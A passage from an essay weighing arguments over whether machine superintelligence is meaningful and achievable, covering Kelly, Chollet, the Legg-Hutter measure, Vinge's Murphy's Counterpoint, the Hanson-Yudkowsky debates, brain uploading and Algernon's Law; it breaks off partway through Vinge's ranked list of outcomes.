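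He supported this with the engineering rule that no design can be the best at everything. A mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist, he argued, so future machines will differ from us in many ways without being above us. He pointed to physical machines, which as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting. But after two hundred years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

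*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a response from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found Kelly's arguments unconvincing. Kelly is surely right about the animals, but that doesn't make it meaningless to compare a machine with a person, because some comparisons need no common scale. A student who gets higher marks than another in every subject is the better student, however we weight the subjects. Good's 1965 definition already had this form, since it covers *all* intellectual activities. Someone who accepts everything Kelly says about the many dimensions of intelligence can still ask whether one machine might exceed people on all of them.

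Kelly thought that none would, but this is a prediction about engineering that the rule about trade-offs supports only weakly. A general mind doesn't have to beat every specialist machine to surpass people, who are themselves generalists built under tight limits of energy and size. It can also use the specialist machines, as a person uses a calculator.

Kelly also asked why we should assume that the limit of intelligence is far above us, since every physical quantity we know of seems to be finite: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" This is a fair question for anyone who claims that intelligence has no limit. But a finite limit can still be far above us, and Kelly says that machines exceed us in arithmetic and in some kinds of memory, so we are far from the maximum on at least those dimensions. Another of his remarks is relevant to Sullivan. Kelly noted that all universal computers are equivalent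 only if one ignores time and memory, and that "real time makes a huge difference". He meant this as an argument against human-like minds in silicon, but it is at least as strong an argument against the idea that a slow mind can always keep up with a fast one.

### Is all intelligence specialized?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* in the same year. He went further than Kelly and denied that general intelligence exists. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary, which begins "Intelligence is situational". On this view, a brain is one part of a larger system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and it makes no sense to imagine raising the intelligence of one part by itself.

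Chollet's most general argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. A method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Chollet concluded that any intelligence is specialized for a particular kind of problem, as an octopus's is for being an octopus and a human's is for being human.

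Yudkowsky answered with coin tosses. Consider three ways of predicting the next toss of a coin that may be biased:

- The first always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is perfect if the coin happens to have that bias and poor otherwise.
- The second is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of 1 in 6. It learns any fixed bias within a few hundred tosses.
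- The third is a person, who can learn the bias and can also notice a pattern such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would never find this pattern and would settle on a one-third chance of heads each time.

Each method copes with a wider range of coins than the one before. If every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely, none of them would do better than a blind guess, which is the theorem's conclusion. But in that case a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. Our world has regularities, and these make some methods more general than others. People, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon, even though evolution didn't prepare them for it, because the physical laws they learned on Earth still hold there.

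This reply answers the objection based on the theorem, but Chollet's empirical arguments are harder to dismiss. He doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would even learn to move its eight arms. Yudkowsky conceded that the brain's control of movement might be that specialized, but expected that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, since they learn to fly airplanes. Chollet also pointed out that children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence, which suggests that much of it is stored in culture. Yudkowsky replied that there was no selection pressure to build in what the environment always supplied, so we can infer little from the human need for culture about what a designer could build in.

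His counterexample was Go. Human masters learn from other masters and from centuries of recorded games, and no beginner could reinvent all that knowledge alone. AlphaGo started from a store of human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none and surpassed it after three days of self-play. However, the rules of Go are simple and fully known, so the program could generate as much experience as it needed, while medicine can't be learned through self-play. Yudkowsky observed that humanity also taught itself, since it had no aliens to learn from. That is true, but it took billions of people many centuries of contact with the real world.

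Chollet has since restated his doubt in a post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, that calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The post compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder. Past a certain point, the ball is so nearly round that further improvement hardly matters. Towell agrees that intelligence is not like height but considers the post mostly wrong. Chollet is right that this efficiency has a limit, since no mind can get more out of its evidence than the evidence contains. But the comparison gives no reason to think that people are already near that limit. Even a mind that learned no more from each example than we do could have far more examples, consider more of them at once and work through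 them much faster.

### The Legg and Hutter measure

Yudkowsky ranked only a few methods. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to give every possible agent a score. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they summed up many informal definitions by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

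Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game is one example, a maze another.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
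- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It measures success.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, in the sense of the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so that an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth.
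- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weights address the "no free lunch" problem. If all environments counted equally, clever agents would have no advantage on average, but simple, regular environments count for more, and learning helps in those. The measure also makes no reference to people, so it can in principle rank a goldfish, a person and a machine on one scale. The score has a maximum because no agent can do better than the best possible choice of actions, so "far beyond human" can't mean an unlimited score.

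Nobody can compute the score, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. More seriously, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a perverse choice of language can put almost any agent near the top or the bottom of the scale. They also showed that no agent beats another across all computable environments, since some odd environment always rewards the loser's behavior. This affects the answer to Kelly above, because a machine can surpass people in everything only if "everything" means a limited range of tasks, such as the ones people care about.

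It is also unclear how a difference in score relates to anything we would notice. Our world presumably takes a very long program to describe, so it has very little weight in the measure, and an agent's success in it barely changes the total score. Legg and Hutter showed that general intelligence can be defined without reference to human beings, but they did not provide a way to tell how far a given machine's intelligence exceeds ours.

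### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom took a less mathematical approach in *Superintelligence* and distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence is much the same as Vinge's weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present mind or group across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly more intelligent in kind.

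"Far beyond" has a plain meaning for speed. A mind that does a year's thinking in an hour is nearly nine thousand times as fast as ours, and it could do roughly what a person could do with that much more time. The number of minds is almost as easy to state but harder to interpret, because extra minds help only as far as the work can be divided among them. Bostrom therefore expected collective superintelligence to excel at problems that divide easily into parts.

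Quality has no unit of measurement. Bostrom explained it by saying that such a mind would be at least as superior to ours as ours is to an elephant's, a dolphin's or a chimpanzee's, so he too relied on a comparison with animals. More usefully, he suggested that all humans may lack some very useful mental abilities, just as some people of normal general intelligence can't recognize faces. Yudkowsky's "codic cortex" is a proposed example of such an ability. We can then describe a gain in quality one ability at a time, by naming problems that a mind with the ability solves easily and that people without it solve slowly or never. Much remains unknown, however, because we can't list the abilities that nobody has.

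### Do abilities rise together?

If Kelly is right that minds vary in many independent directions, then a machine's score on one kind of test should do little to predict its score on another. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, examined this using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the difference between models. It found one large component, and models that scored highly on it tended to do well on nearly every test. A second, smaller component distinguished models that were good at long tasks with software tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples, hence "Claudiness".

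The first result counts against the idea that progress in AI consists of gains in unrelated talents, but it doesn't show that intelligence is a single thing. Newer models generally have more computing power and training data, and developers work on many skills at once, so scores would rise together even if the skills had little to do with one another. A rising general score also doesn't mean that a model compares equally well with people at everything, because two abilities can improve together while one is far above the best human level and the other well below it. The second component shows that this unevenness also differs between developers' models, which is closer to what Kelly expected.

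The version of the claim that withstands these objections is about performance. A machine would be far beyond human intelligence if it reliably did what the best people and teams could not do in any reasonable time, across nearly all the kinds of problem that people use their minds for. This does not require a single scale of intelligence, minds that we could never understand, or unlimited abilities. It is vague about how wide the margin must be and which problems count, but we could recognize a clear case. Not every stage of the early argument needs a claim this strong. The third link, that a designed mind can design a better one, depends on skill at designing minds, and a machine could be very good at that while being worse than most people at raising a child.

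## Can people design a mind, or is it too complicated?

People have to build a machine that roughly equals them before any machine can surpass them at designing minds. Most of the 1998 commentators accepted that people could do this and attacked the later steps of the argument. Vinge noted in his replies that this was unusual, because the people he normally talked to found a machine of human ability the hardest part to believe. Hardly anyone at the symposium argued for that view, so he made the case himself, treating the difficulty as an engineering problem. Philosophers had already argued for decades that building such a machine was impossible in principle.

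### Objections in principle

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rule book for answering questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he gives perfect answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a program could behave as if it understood a language and still understand nothing. His argument is about consciousness and meaning, and because it assumes that the program performs as well as a native speaker, it can't show that machines would perform worse than people. If a machine could design better machines without understanding them in Searle's sense, each machine could still go on to design a better one just as well.

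The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that there is a limit to what computers can do. He relied on Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. In his view, mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their thinking can't be a computation. The usual reply is that they can see only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the formal system can normally prove this conditional claim too. Penrose also thought that the brain got its extra power from undiscovered physics. If so, engineers might one day build minds that use the same physics, and his argument would rule out only minds that run on digital computers.

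In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A good driver, for example, responds to the whole situation, against a background of bodily experience and everyday life that nobody could write down. This is a strong objection to programmers who try to write that background down, as most AI researchers of the time did. It has less force against a machine that learns a skill through practice. Dreyfus doubted that such a machine would generalize as people do without a human body and human needs, but this was a prediction about what engineers would achieve.

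### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge asked his readers to pretend that it was 2050, that no superhuman machine had appeared, and that they had to write an essay on why this had been obvious all along. The explanation that seemed likeliest to him was a law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every two years or so. According to the Counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, E, grows only as the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

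E = k × log H, where k is a constant

Each doubling of hardware power then adds the same amount to what software can do. If we call that amount one point, hardware a thousand times as powerful adds about ten points, and hardware a million times as powerful adds about twenty. If hardware power doubled every eighteen months, software would gain one point every eighteen months. Software would improve at a constant rate even though hardware power grew exponentially.

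Whether this would keep machines below the human level depends on how large the gap is. If human ability were ten points above the software of 1998, fifteen years would be enough. If it were two hundred points above, the hardware would have to improve by a factor of about 10⁶⁰, which is hopeless. Vinge offered no way to tell which was nearer the truth. He did not claim that the law was true, and he called his wording "a bungle" because he had not defined the effectiveness of software quantitatively.

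He did describe how the law would appear to people living under it. Every attempt to build a very large system would end in a fiasco, "nibbled to death by rats", as many small coordination faults added up. In hindsight, the first famous example would be the Y2K problem, the worry that programs storing the year as two digits would fail in 2000. Analysts in 2050 would say that the designers had tried to exceed the limit.

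### Lanier's case against software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, pointed out that if computers are to design their own successors, someone has to write the software that starts the process. He said people had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could. He also said that software hardly got better as computers got faster, and called this the "Great Shame" of computer science.

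His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. In about 1990 it took an hour. Ten years later he had a laptop that was faster in every respect, and he had to leave the program running overnight. Lanier gave several reasons why this kind of thing happens:

- The work often grows faster than the data. Suppose a program has to compare every file with every other. A thousand times as many files means a million times as much work, so a computer a thousand times as fast will take a thousand times as long.
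- The parts of a system improve at different rates, and the slowest part holds up the rest. Hard disks had grown faster than the connections that read them.
- Old code accumulates, and programmers spend more and more effort on small incompatibilities between pieces of software from different periods.
- Programmers in a hurry leave problems for whoever comes next, and they are in a hurry because the hardware keeps changing.

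Lanier thought the underlying problem was what he called brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends." A single wrong character can stop a program, while an animal with a sore foot can still walk with a limp.

Lanier also considered a way out, in which a neural network running on top of ordinary software might grow with better hardware until it had a flash of insight and rewrote the operating system beneath it. He answered that in every known case, a layer that can change fast can't change very much. For example, germs adapt quickly to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He also expected little from programs that evolve by variation and selection. Researchers had worked on them for more than a decade and produced some impressive isolated results, but they hadn't made software better in general.

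The laptop is good evidence against predicting the date of human-level AI from a chart of chip speeds. It doesn't show that software can't improve, and Lanier conceded that he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. Speech recognition is an important exception because, as Moravec observed at the time, its developers trained their programs for months or years. Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature. The answer might be different for software that nobody writes line by line.

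### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the main obstacle was the complexity of the brain. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity in about 2045 based on his "Law of Accelerating Returns", the claim that information technology improves exponentially. The blogger Al Fin quoted both sides at length in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011). Allen and Greaves wrote that such laws work "until they don't", and that running existing software faster would not be enough. They thought that scientists had to understand human cognition before anyone could write smarter software, and that this understanding was becoming harder to get, a problem they called the "complexity brake". It becomes harder because the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find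 in it, according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lays out the argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. People could get the software for human-level AI by understanding the brain, by duplicating it, or by building something equivalent from scratch. The brake directly slows brain science, and it also slows duplication, because even a perfect scan is useless to engineers who don't know how the parts behave. Allen and Greaves thought building from scratch was no easier, since AI research was far from its goal and had a brake of its own. AI Impacts replied that general remarks about slow progress can't settle whether a field will reach a particular point by a particular date. Even if Allen and Greaves were right about 2045, the brake would only delay a designed mind unless it eventually stopped progress.

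Kurzweil replied that the genome contains the brain's design and is too small to specify every structure separately. If every structure in the brain were unique, as he took Allen to be saying, the design would require hundreds of trillions of bytes. His earlier reply to Lanier, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, put the human genome at about 800 million bytes, or only about 23 million without the repeated sequences, which was less than Microsoft Word. Kurzweil estimated that describing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take a million times as much information as the genome contains, so the genome must specify processes that start from random connections and then organize themselves, rather than list each connection. It also uses the same structures repeatedly. He granted that experience adds much more information, but said an AI system can learn from experience too.

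This means designers don't have to specify a mind connection by connection, but it doesn't show that they can find the short description. Twenty-three million bytes is 184 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 184 million possible descriptions of that length, and nearly all of them produce nothing. The genome also needs a living cell to read it, much as a short program may depend on a large library that someone else wrote. Al Fin added that Kurzweil shouldn't confuse the cerebellum, one of his examples of repetition, with the far more complex cerebrum.

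Kurzweil conceded more than he needed to by agreeing that researchers had to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, even though he noted that much of AI had advanced without such knowledge. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) rejected the premise that such understanding is needed. He argued that people could build a mind without understanding it, because they can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Good had made a similar point in 1965 about learning rather than scanning. He expected designers to set up a large network and let it learn meaning on its own.

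### A few big insights or many small ones?

The size of the task also depends on how many separate discoveries it requires. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 1998. Yudkowsky had described the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". On 10 September Hanson wrote that if most of the progress came from half a dozen big insights, someone should be able to fit them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He said this was very far from the case, which suggested that AI depended on a great many little insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate.

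Yudkowsky replied the same day with a sentence or so for each of his five big wins:

- **HEARSAY II**, a speech-understanding program from the 1970s. Don't arrange procedures in a hierarchy. Use many little ones that respond to shared data and change it.
- **David Marr's theory of vision.** Extract simple features from the pixels, and complex features from the simple ones.
- **Neural networks.** Catch a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.
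- **Copycat**, a program that finds analogies. Build each analogy out of smaller links between features, and let the high-level links hold it together.
- **EURISKO**, a program by Douglas Lenat. Rules of thumb that apply to any subject can also improve rules of thumb.

Yudkowsky denied that reading a short page would make someone an expert. The central insight of general relativity can be stated in two sentences: gravity is a curvature of space-time, and an object in free fall follows a straight line through it. Understanding them takes years. Yudkowsky is right that an insight can be brief and still hard to master, so Hanson's test doesn't work as he intended. But students spend many of those years learning the smaller pieces of mathematics and physics needed to use the two sentences, and Hanson was talking about pieces like these.

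Hanson also cited Lenat's own conclusion, after writing EURISKO, that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that further progress depended on collecting small pieces of knowledge. Lenat's next project was Cyc, whose staff entered everyday facts by hand in a formal language. Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong." He argued that Cyc had failed all its major goals and that common-sense knowledge obviously couldn't take the form of a semantic net, a web of labeled concepts and relations. He wrote that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with a lot of smaller ones. That was a fair judgment of Cyc, but a mind might still need a vast stock of small pieces of knowledge, acquired in some other way.

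On 14 September Peter McCluskey, another symposium commentator, questioned the five wins. He noted that research on neural networks had begun in the 1940s and that it was "still pretty hard to prove" they had helped progress towards AI. Marr had changed how researchers thought about vision, but McCluskey saw few signs of a sudden effect on the software people used. He didn't think the three programs looked enough like big wins to be worth considering. If advances like these did produce the singularity, he wrote, the average person would take a century or so to notice.

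Another list member, John Clark, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery went up astronomically. A faster rate might matter a great deal once machines were making the discoveries, but it doesn't help with the first step, where people have to make them.

Both sides may have drawn too sharp a contrast between large and small changes. Yudkowsky argued against gradual change by citing a new model of evolution by a biologist named Orr. In that model, a few mutations have large effects but most have small ones, with the number rising exponentially as the effects shrink. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, later described a similar pattern in the program that won a challenge to beat the best human players at the board game Arimaa. Over a year, the program had gained about 400 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players.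 Two changes added about 80 points each, together some 40 percent of the gain. A few others added 25 to 35 points each, and many added less.

### From AlphaGo Zero to language models

Nearly twenty years after the exchange about the page, Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero had supported his side. The program learned without human games, and it was simpler than its predecessor, AlphaGo, which had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both. A search looked ahead from the moves the network proposed and usually found better ones. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, and the improved network guided a better search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

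In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence against a view that Hanson had defended when the two debated again in 2008. As Yudkowsky understood it, Hanson expected that adapting AI to any particular field would take many components, which a market of companies would develop and sell to one another. Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero was "much simpler than that" and did without what people had learned about Go over the centuries. The method also applied to other games. Within two months DeepMind had announced AlphaZero, which *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes as able to learn any two-player game of strategy from its rules, given enough hardware.

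But AlphaGo Zero did little to settle the argument over Cyc and common sense, because a program that learns only from playing a board game doesn't need everyday facts, such as that water is wet. After an earlier success in Go, Hanson had said on Overcoming Bias that he would be persuaded by a group of AI programs with more economic scope and generality than most, and whose gains came in larger steps.

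Language models come much closer to meeting that request. Their training begins with a network whose connection strengths are random numbers. The network receives a passage of text and guesses the next word or part of a word. The training program then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each connection's strength would have improved the guess, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and further rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify. Programmers don't enter any facts about grammar, history or water. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the post applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. He said that a very simple, off-the-shelf architecture with a lot of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialized algorithms,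 even without extra training for the task.

This settles the part of the dispute about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score both men's predictions, notes that advanced AI systems don't need to import anything from Cyc, which is far less capable. It also finds that Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011. That year, Allen said that brittle AI programs couldn't work out, for example, that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. One reader replied in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* that once an AI could infer this, AI with full human generality would probably not be far off. Language models now routinely make such inferences.

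Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and right that people could describe a very powerful method briefly, but he was much less successful at picking the method. In his post of 10 September 1998, he wrote that the major gap in his own design was the formation of symbols, and that the architecture would be the next bottleneck. Neural networks were one of five items on his list, and HEARSAY II, Copycat and EURISKO contributed little to later language models. He also concluded from Go that the skills people have accumulated are worth very little. Language models are poor evidence for that, because most of what they learn comes from human writing.

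Hanson's general picture of intelligence has held up better than his example. In a later list of his views, quoted by Muehlhauser, he still stressed "a mass of capable detail". A large language model fits this picture, because its competence is spread across billions of adjustable numbers in a way that nobody can reduce to a few principles. But Hanson was wrong to accept Lenat's claim that people would have to gather the detail piece by piece. Hanson's one-page test would now give a mixed result. The core of the method fits on a page, but someone who had read only that page could not train a leading model, even with the money and the chips, because preparing the data and keeping the training stable require so much practical knowledge.

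McCluskey's doubts about neural networks were reasonable given the results available in 1998. But his estimate of a century was far too long, because ordinary people were talking with neural networks within about 25 years.

### Trained more than designed

To tell whether the world was heading for Murphy's Counterpoint or for superhuman machines, Vinge had suggested watching how people built their largest systems. Software disasters would be a poor guide, because some would happen in either case. If people kept treating the work as "software engineering", with deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they began to get results from powerful hardware by "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the singularity was probably on its way. He guessed that ten or fifteen years later, people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

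The prediction was good, and its timing was nearly right. In 2012 a neural network won the best-known contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and over the next decade trained networks took over speech recognition, translation and much else. Developers now use biological language. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a roadmap for AI development from 2025 onwards, says that engineers "grow" a program on a huge amount of data. It adds that the program's inner workings are about as obscure as the human genome, which scientists can read from end to end but mostly can't interpret.

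Trained systems resemble biology only to a point, because the calculation that adjusts their connections is ordinary mathematics and probably not what brains do. Vinge's sign is evidence only that people have found a way around one obstacle. It doesn't establish that the later steps in the argument are correct, or even that trained systems aren't subject to a logarithmic law of their own.

He was also too hopeful about reliability. He expected the biological approach to be more dependable for very large systems, and he thought people would accept some animal unpredictability even where lives were at stake, as they had when they relied on dogs. The same roadmap criticizes people for tolerating errors from AI that they would accept nowhere else. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that unless developers carefully restrict how an AI system is used, unusual cases that it handles badly will keep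 turning up, and finding and correcting them all takes decades. He adds that people who see a system perform one task well usually overestimate what else it can do. If Brooks is right, a trained system could appear to reach the general range of human ability some time before it does.

Lanier's complaint that software is brittle applies less well to trained networks. He wrote that software demands perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics", but a trained network is itself statistical and will usually answer a misspelled question as well as a correct one. He also complained that AI was turning into a craft whose practitioners hoped for software that would evolve and had stopped caring how it worked. This described what followed rather accurately, though he was wrong to think that little would come of it.

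Others have since applied the complexity objection to trained systems. Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, proposed that AI systems built on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, may have a critical level of complexity beyond which their performance would abruptly plateau or become unstable. They explored the idea with simulations, which can show how such a threshold would behave but not whether real networks have one.

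This changes what "design" means in the first link. The people who build a language model choose its architecture, its training data and the measure of success. They try many variations and keep the ones that work, as Good expected when he wrote of successive approximation. They don't choose the mechanisms that form inside the network, and often can't identify them. The complexity brake applies when people must understand a mind before they can build it, but training lets them build one without that understanding.

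This shortcut weakens a later step in the argument, where Good took for granted that a more intelligent machine would be a better designer. If design mostly means choosing what to train and seeing how it turns out, a more intelligent designer should make better choices, but it would still have to run the training to find out whether they were good.

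## Why design a mind rather than copy or enhance a brain?

Training a large network is one way to build a mind without first understanding how minds work. Copying an existing brain might be another, and a third possibility is to improve an existing brain. To compare these routes with mind design, we need to ask how far each could go, how soon it could work and what people would have to know first.

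### Copying a brain

Brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people learned to model small units of the brain before they learned to make a human-level AI. Emulation is attractive because it takes less understanding than designing a mind. People can run an old program on a new computer without knowing how the program works, as long as they can imitate the old machine's instructions exactly. Similarly, if engineers could model each kind of brain cell accurately and record how all of one person's brain cells connect, the copy should think as that person does, even if nobody could explain how.

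Hanson expected a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads. Employers could make as many copies of a well-trained worker as their computers could run, so wages would fall. Uploads who copied themselves freely would soon outnumber the rest, and Darwinian evolution would again become a powerful influence on human values. He still expected total wealth to rise. The economy would change enormously in this scenario, although no worker would need to be more intelligent than the person whose brain was copied.

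Bostrom treated uploading as a fallback in his comment for the 1998 symposium. He wrote that with hardware more powerful than a brain, people could either develop an AI from scratch, using methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, or upload outstanding people and run them at high speed. His intuition was that developing AI from scratch would succeed fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. If the software proved very hard to develop, the first superintelligences might be uploads, and if uploading was impossible too, everyone would have to wait. AI built from scratch did advance before uploading, though his estimate of a few years was too optimistic.

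Hanson kept this scenario out of the debate because he believed Vinge had disavowed it. Vinge answered, in a post that Finney and colleagues include, that he hadn't written it off. He said uploading had "a special virtue" because it avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. But he added that its most conservative form gives only weak superhumanity. Uploads on a faster computer would seem superhuman to the outside world, but they "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would leave them within the limits of the original blueprint.

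An upload is a program, however, so people could edit it and undo any change that failed. But to know which changes to try, they would need some of the understanding that copying let them skip. Chalmers later made a related demand, that people be able to extend a method. A thousand fast copies of the best AI researchers might instead design a better mind from scratch, in which case uploading would have been an indirect route to designing one.

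### Algernon's Law

Vinge thought that improving people was probably easier than building AI. The best-known argument against improving people by altering their brains is Algernon's Law, Yudkowsky's claim that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. He named it after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*.

If a small genetic change, such as one that raised the level of some brain chemical, could make people much more intelligent at no cost, it should have arisen by mutation many times. The people who had it should have left more descendants, so by now we would all have it. Since we don't, the change either doesn't work or has a cost. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) said that the brain is at a "local optimum", meaning that every small change to its present design makes it worse by evolution's standard, although a very different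 design might be much better.

Yet the page is a guide to enhancing intelligence by neurosurgery. Yudkowsky compared the law to Murphy's Law, which engineers have to know but can plan around, and he suggested three ways to do that:

- **Accept the cost.** A surgeon might stimulate one part of a child's brain so that a particular ability took over neurons from others. The adult would have blind spots, but might solve problems that nobody else could.
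- **Make several changes at once.** Each might be harmful alone, so natural selection would take eons to assemble the set, but a designer could put it together deliberately.
- **Want something other than descendants.** Self-deception helps people win arguments and gain power. Someone who cares more about the truth might be glad to have it switched off.

These proposals are speculative, and he had no experiments to support them. His own example of boredom and frustration shows how easily they could go wrong. A Sphex wasp drags a paralyzed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, then goes in to check the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again, and one wasp did this forty times. A person would get frustrated and try something else. An operation that removed frustration to give someone endless willpower might also remove what makes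 them change their approach.

Yudkowsky later put Algernon's Law more cautiously. In a 2002 exchange, he argued that evolution leaves complex systems with more and more places where a small change can help. The writer Damien Broderick asked what had happened to the law, and Yudkowsky restated it to say that a simple enhancement is "probably" a disadvantage.

Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), gave the idea a more useful form. They observe that people who tamper with complex evolved systems they don't understand often fail or make things worse. According to *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, they therefore ask of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer. The first is that the trade-offs have changed. For example, a brain that burned more energy was dangerous when food was scarce,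 but it would matter little to someone with plenty to eat. The second is that we value something evolution didn't select for, and the third is that evolution had no way of producing the change. Yudkowsky had already made the last two points, but Bostrom and Sandberg turn the argument from a prohibition into a challenge. A researcher has to explain why evolution hasn't already made the change before expecting a proposal to work.

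The challenge is strongest against drugs and changes to single genes, because mutations could easily have had the same effects. It is much weaker against implants, because mutations couldn't have produced a computer chip. It doesn't apply to mind design, because a designer doesn't have to start from the human brain.

### Tools, networks and firms

Algernon's Law doesn't apply to tools either. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in 1956, and *Intelligence augmentation*, a page of notes from 1994, lists machines "à la Calvin or Ashby" as possible methods, along with education and genetic tampering. It says drugs "don't seem to work (yet)". Vinge agreed in 1998 that amplification might develop slowly, but he thought it could become explosive once it happened and could "sneak up on us" from research that didn't seem relevant.

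Enhancing people with computer tools remains a separate route only for a limited time. For some years after Deep Blue, a strong chess player with a computer could beat the computer alone, but the person had less to add as the programs improved. A tool that does most of the thinking is a designed mind with a human assistant, and improving it requires solving the problems of mind design.

In a post of 13 September 1998 called *Singularity: been there, done that*, Damien Sullivan argued that superhuman minds already existed. He observed that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, but companies produce both. A chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but makes decisions based on more processing than any one person could do. Sullivan described the market as an ocean of minds in which large structures, such as the one that put men on the Moon, form when people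 need them and then dissolve. He thought direct links between brains would make this process more efficient and perhaps more honest, but would not change its type. In his view, the singularity had already happened, as a product of "language, money, writing, and law". Vinge recalled someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference saying much the same.

Sullivan was right that organizations accomplish things far beyond any individual, and anyone who defines superintelligence by results has to explain why Boeing doesn't qualify. Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence excludes Boeing and every other existing group. But whatever the definition, a firm consists of human minds, which think at human speed and exchange ideas by talking and writing. It can hire more people and organize them better, but it can't make them think a thousand times faster or give them an ability that no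 person has.

Even a very large group can lose to one expert. In 1999 Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who had expert advisers and chose each move by vote. Voting is a poor way to organize a team, so a well-run firm might have done better, but it could only have played moves that someone in it thought of.

### Vinge's ranking

In his post of 16 September, Vinge said which outcomes he would bet on, while calling it "really foolish" to do so. From most to least probable, they were:

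1. A very hard takeoff from finely distributed systems, in which large numbers of small processors or programs work together.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with the next.
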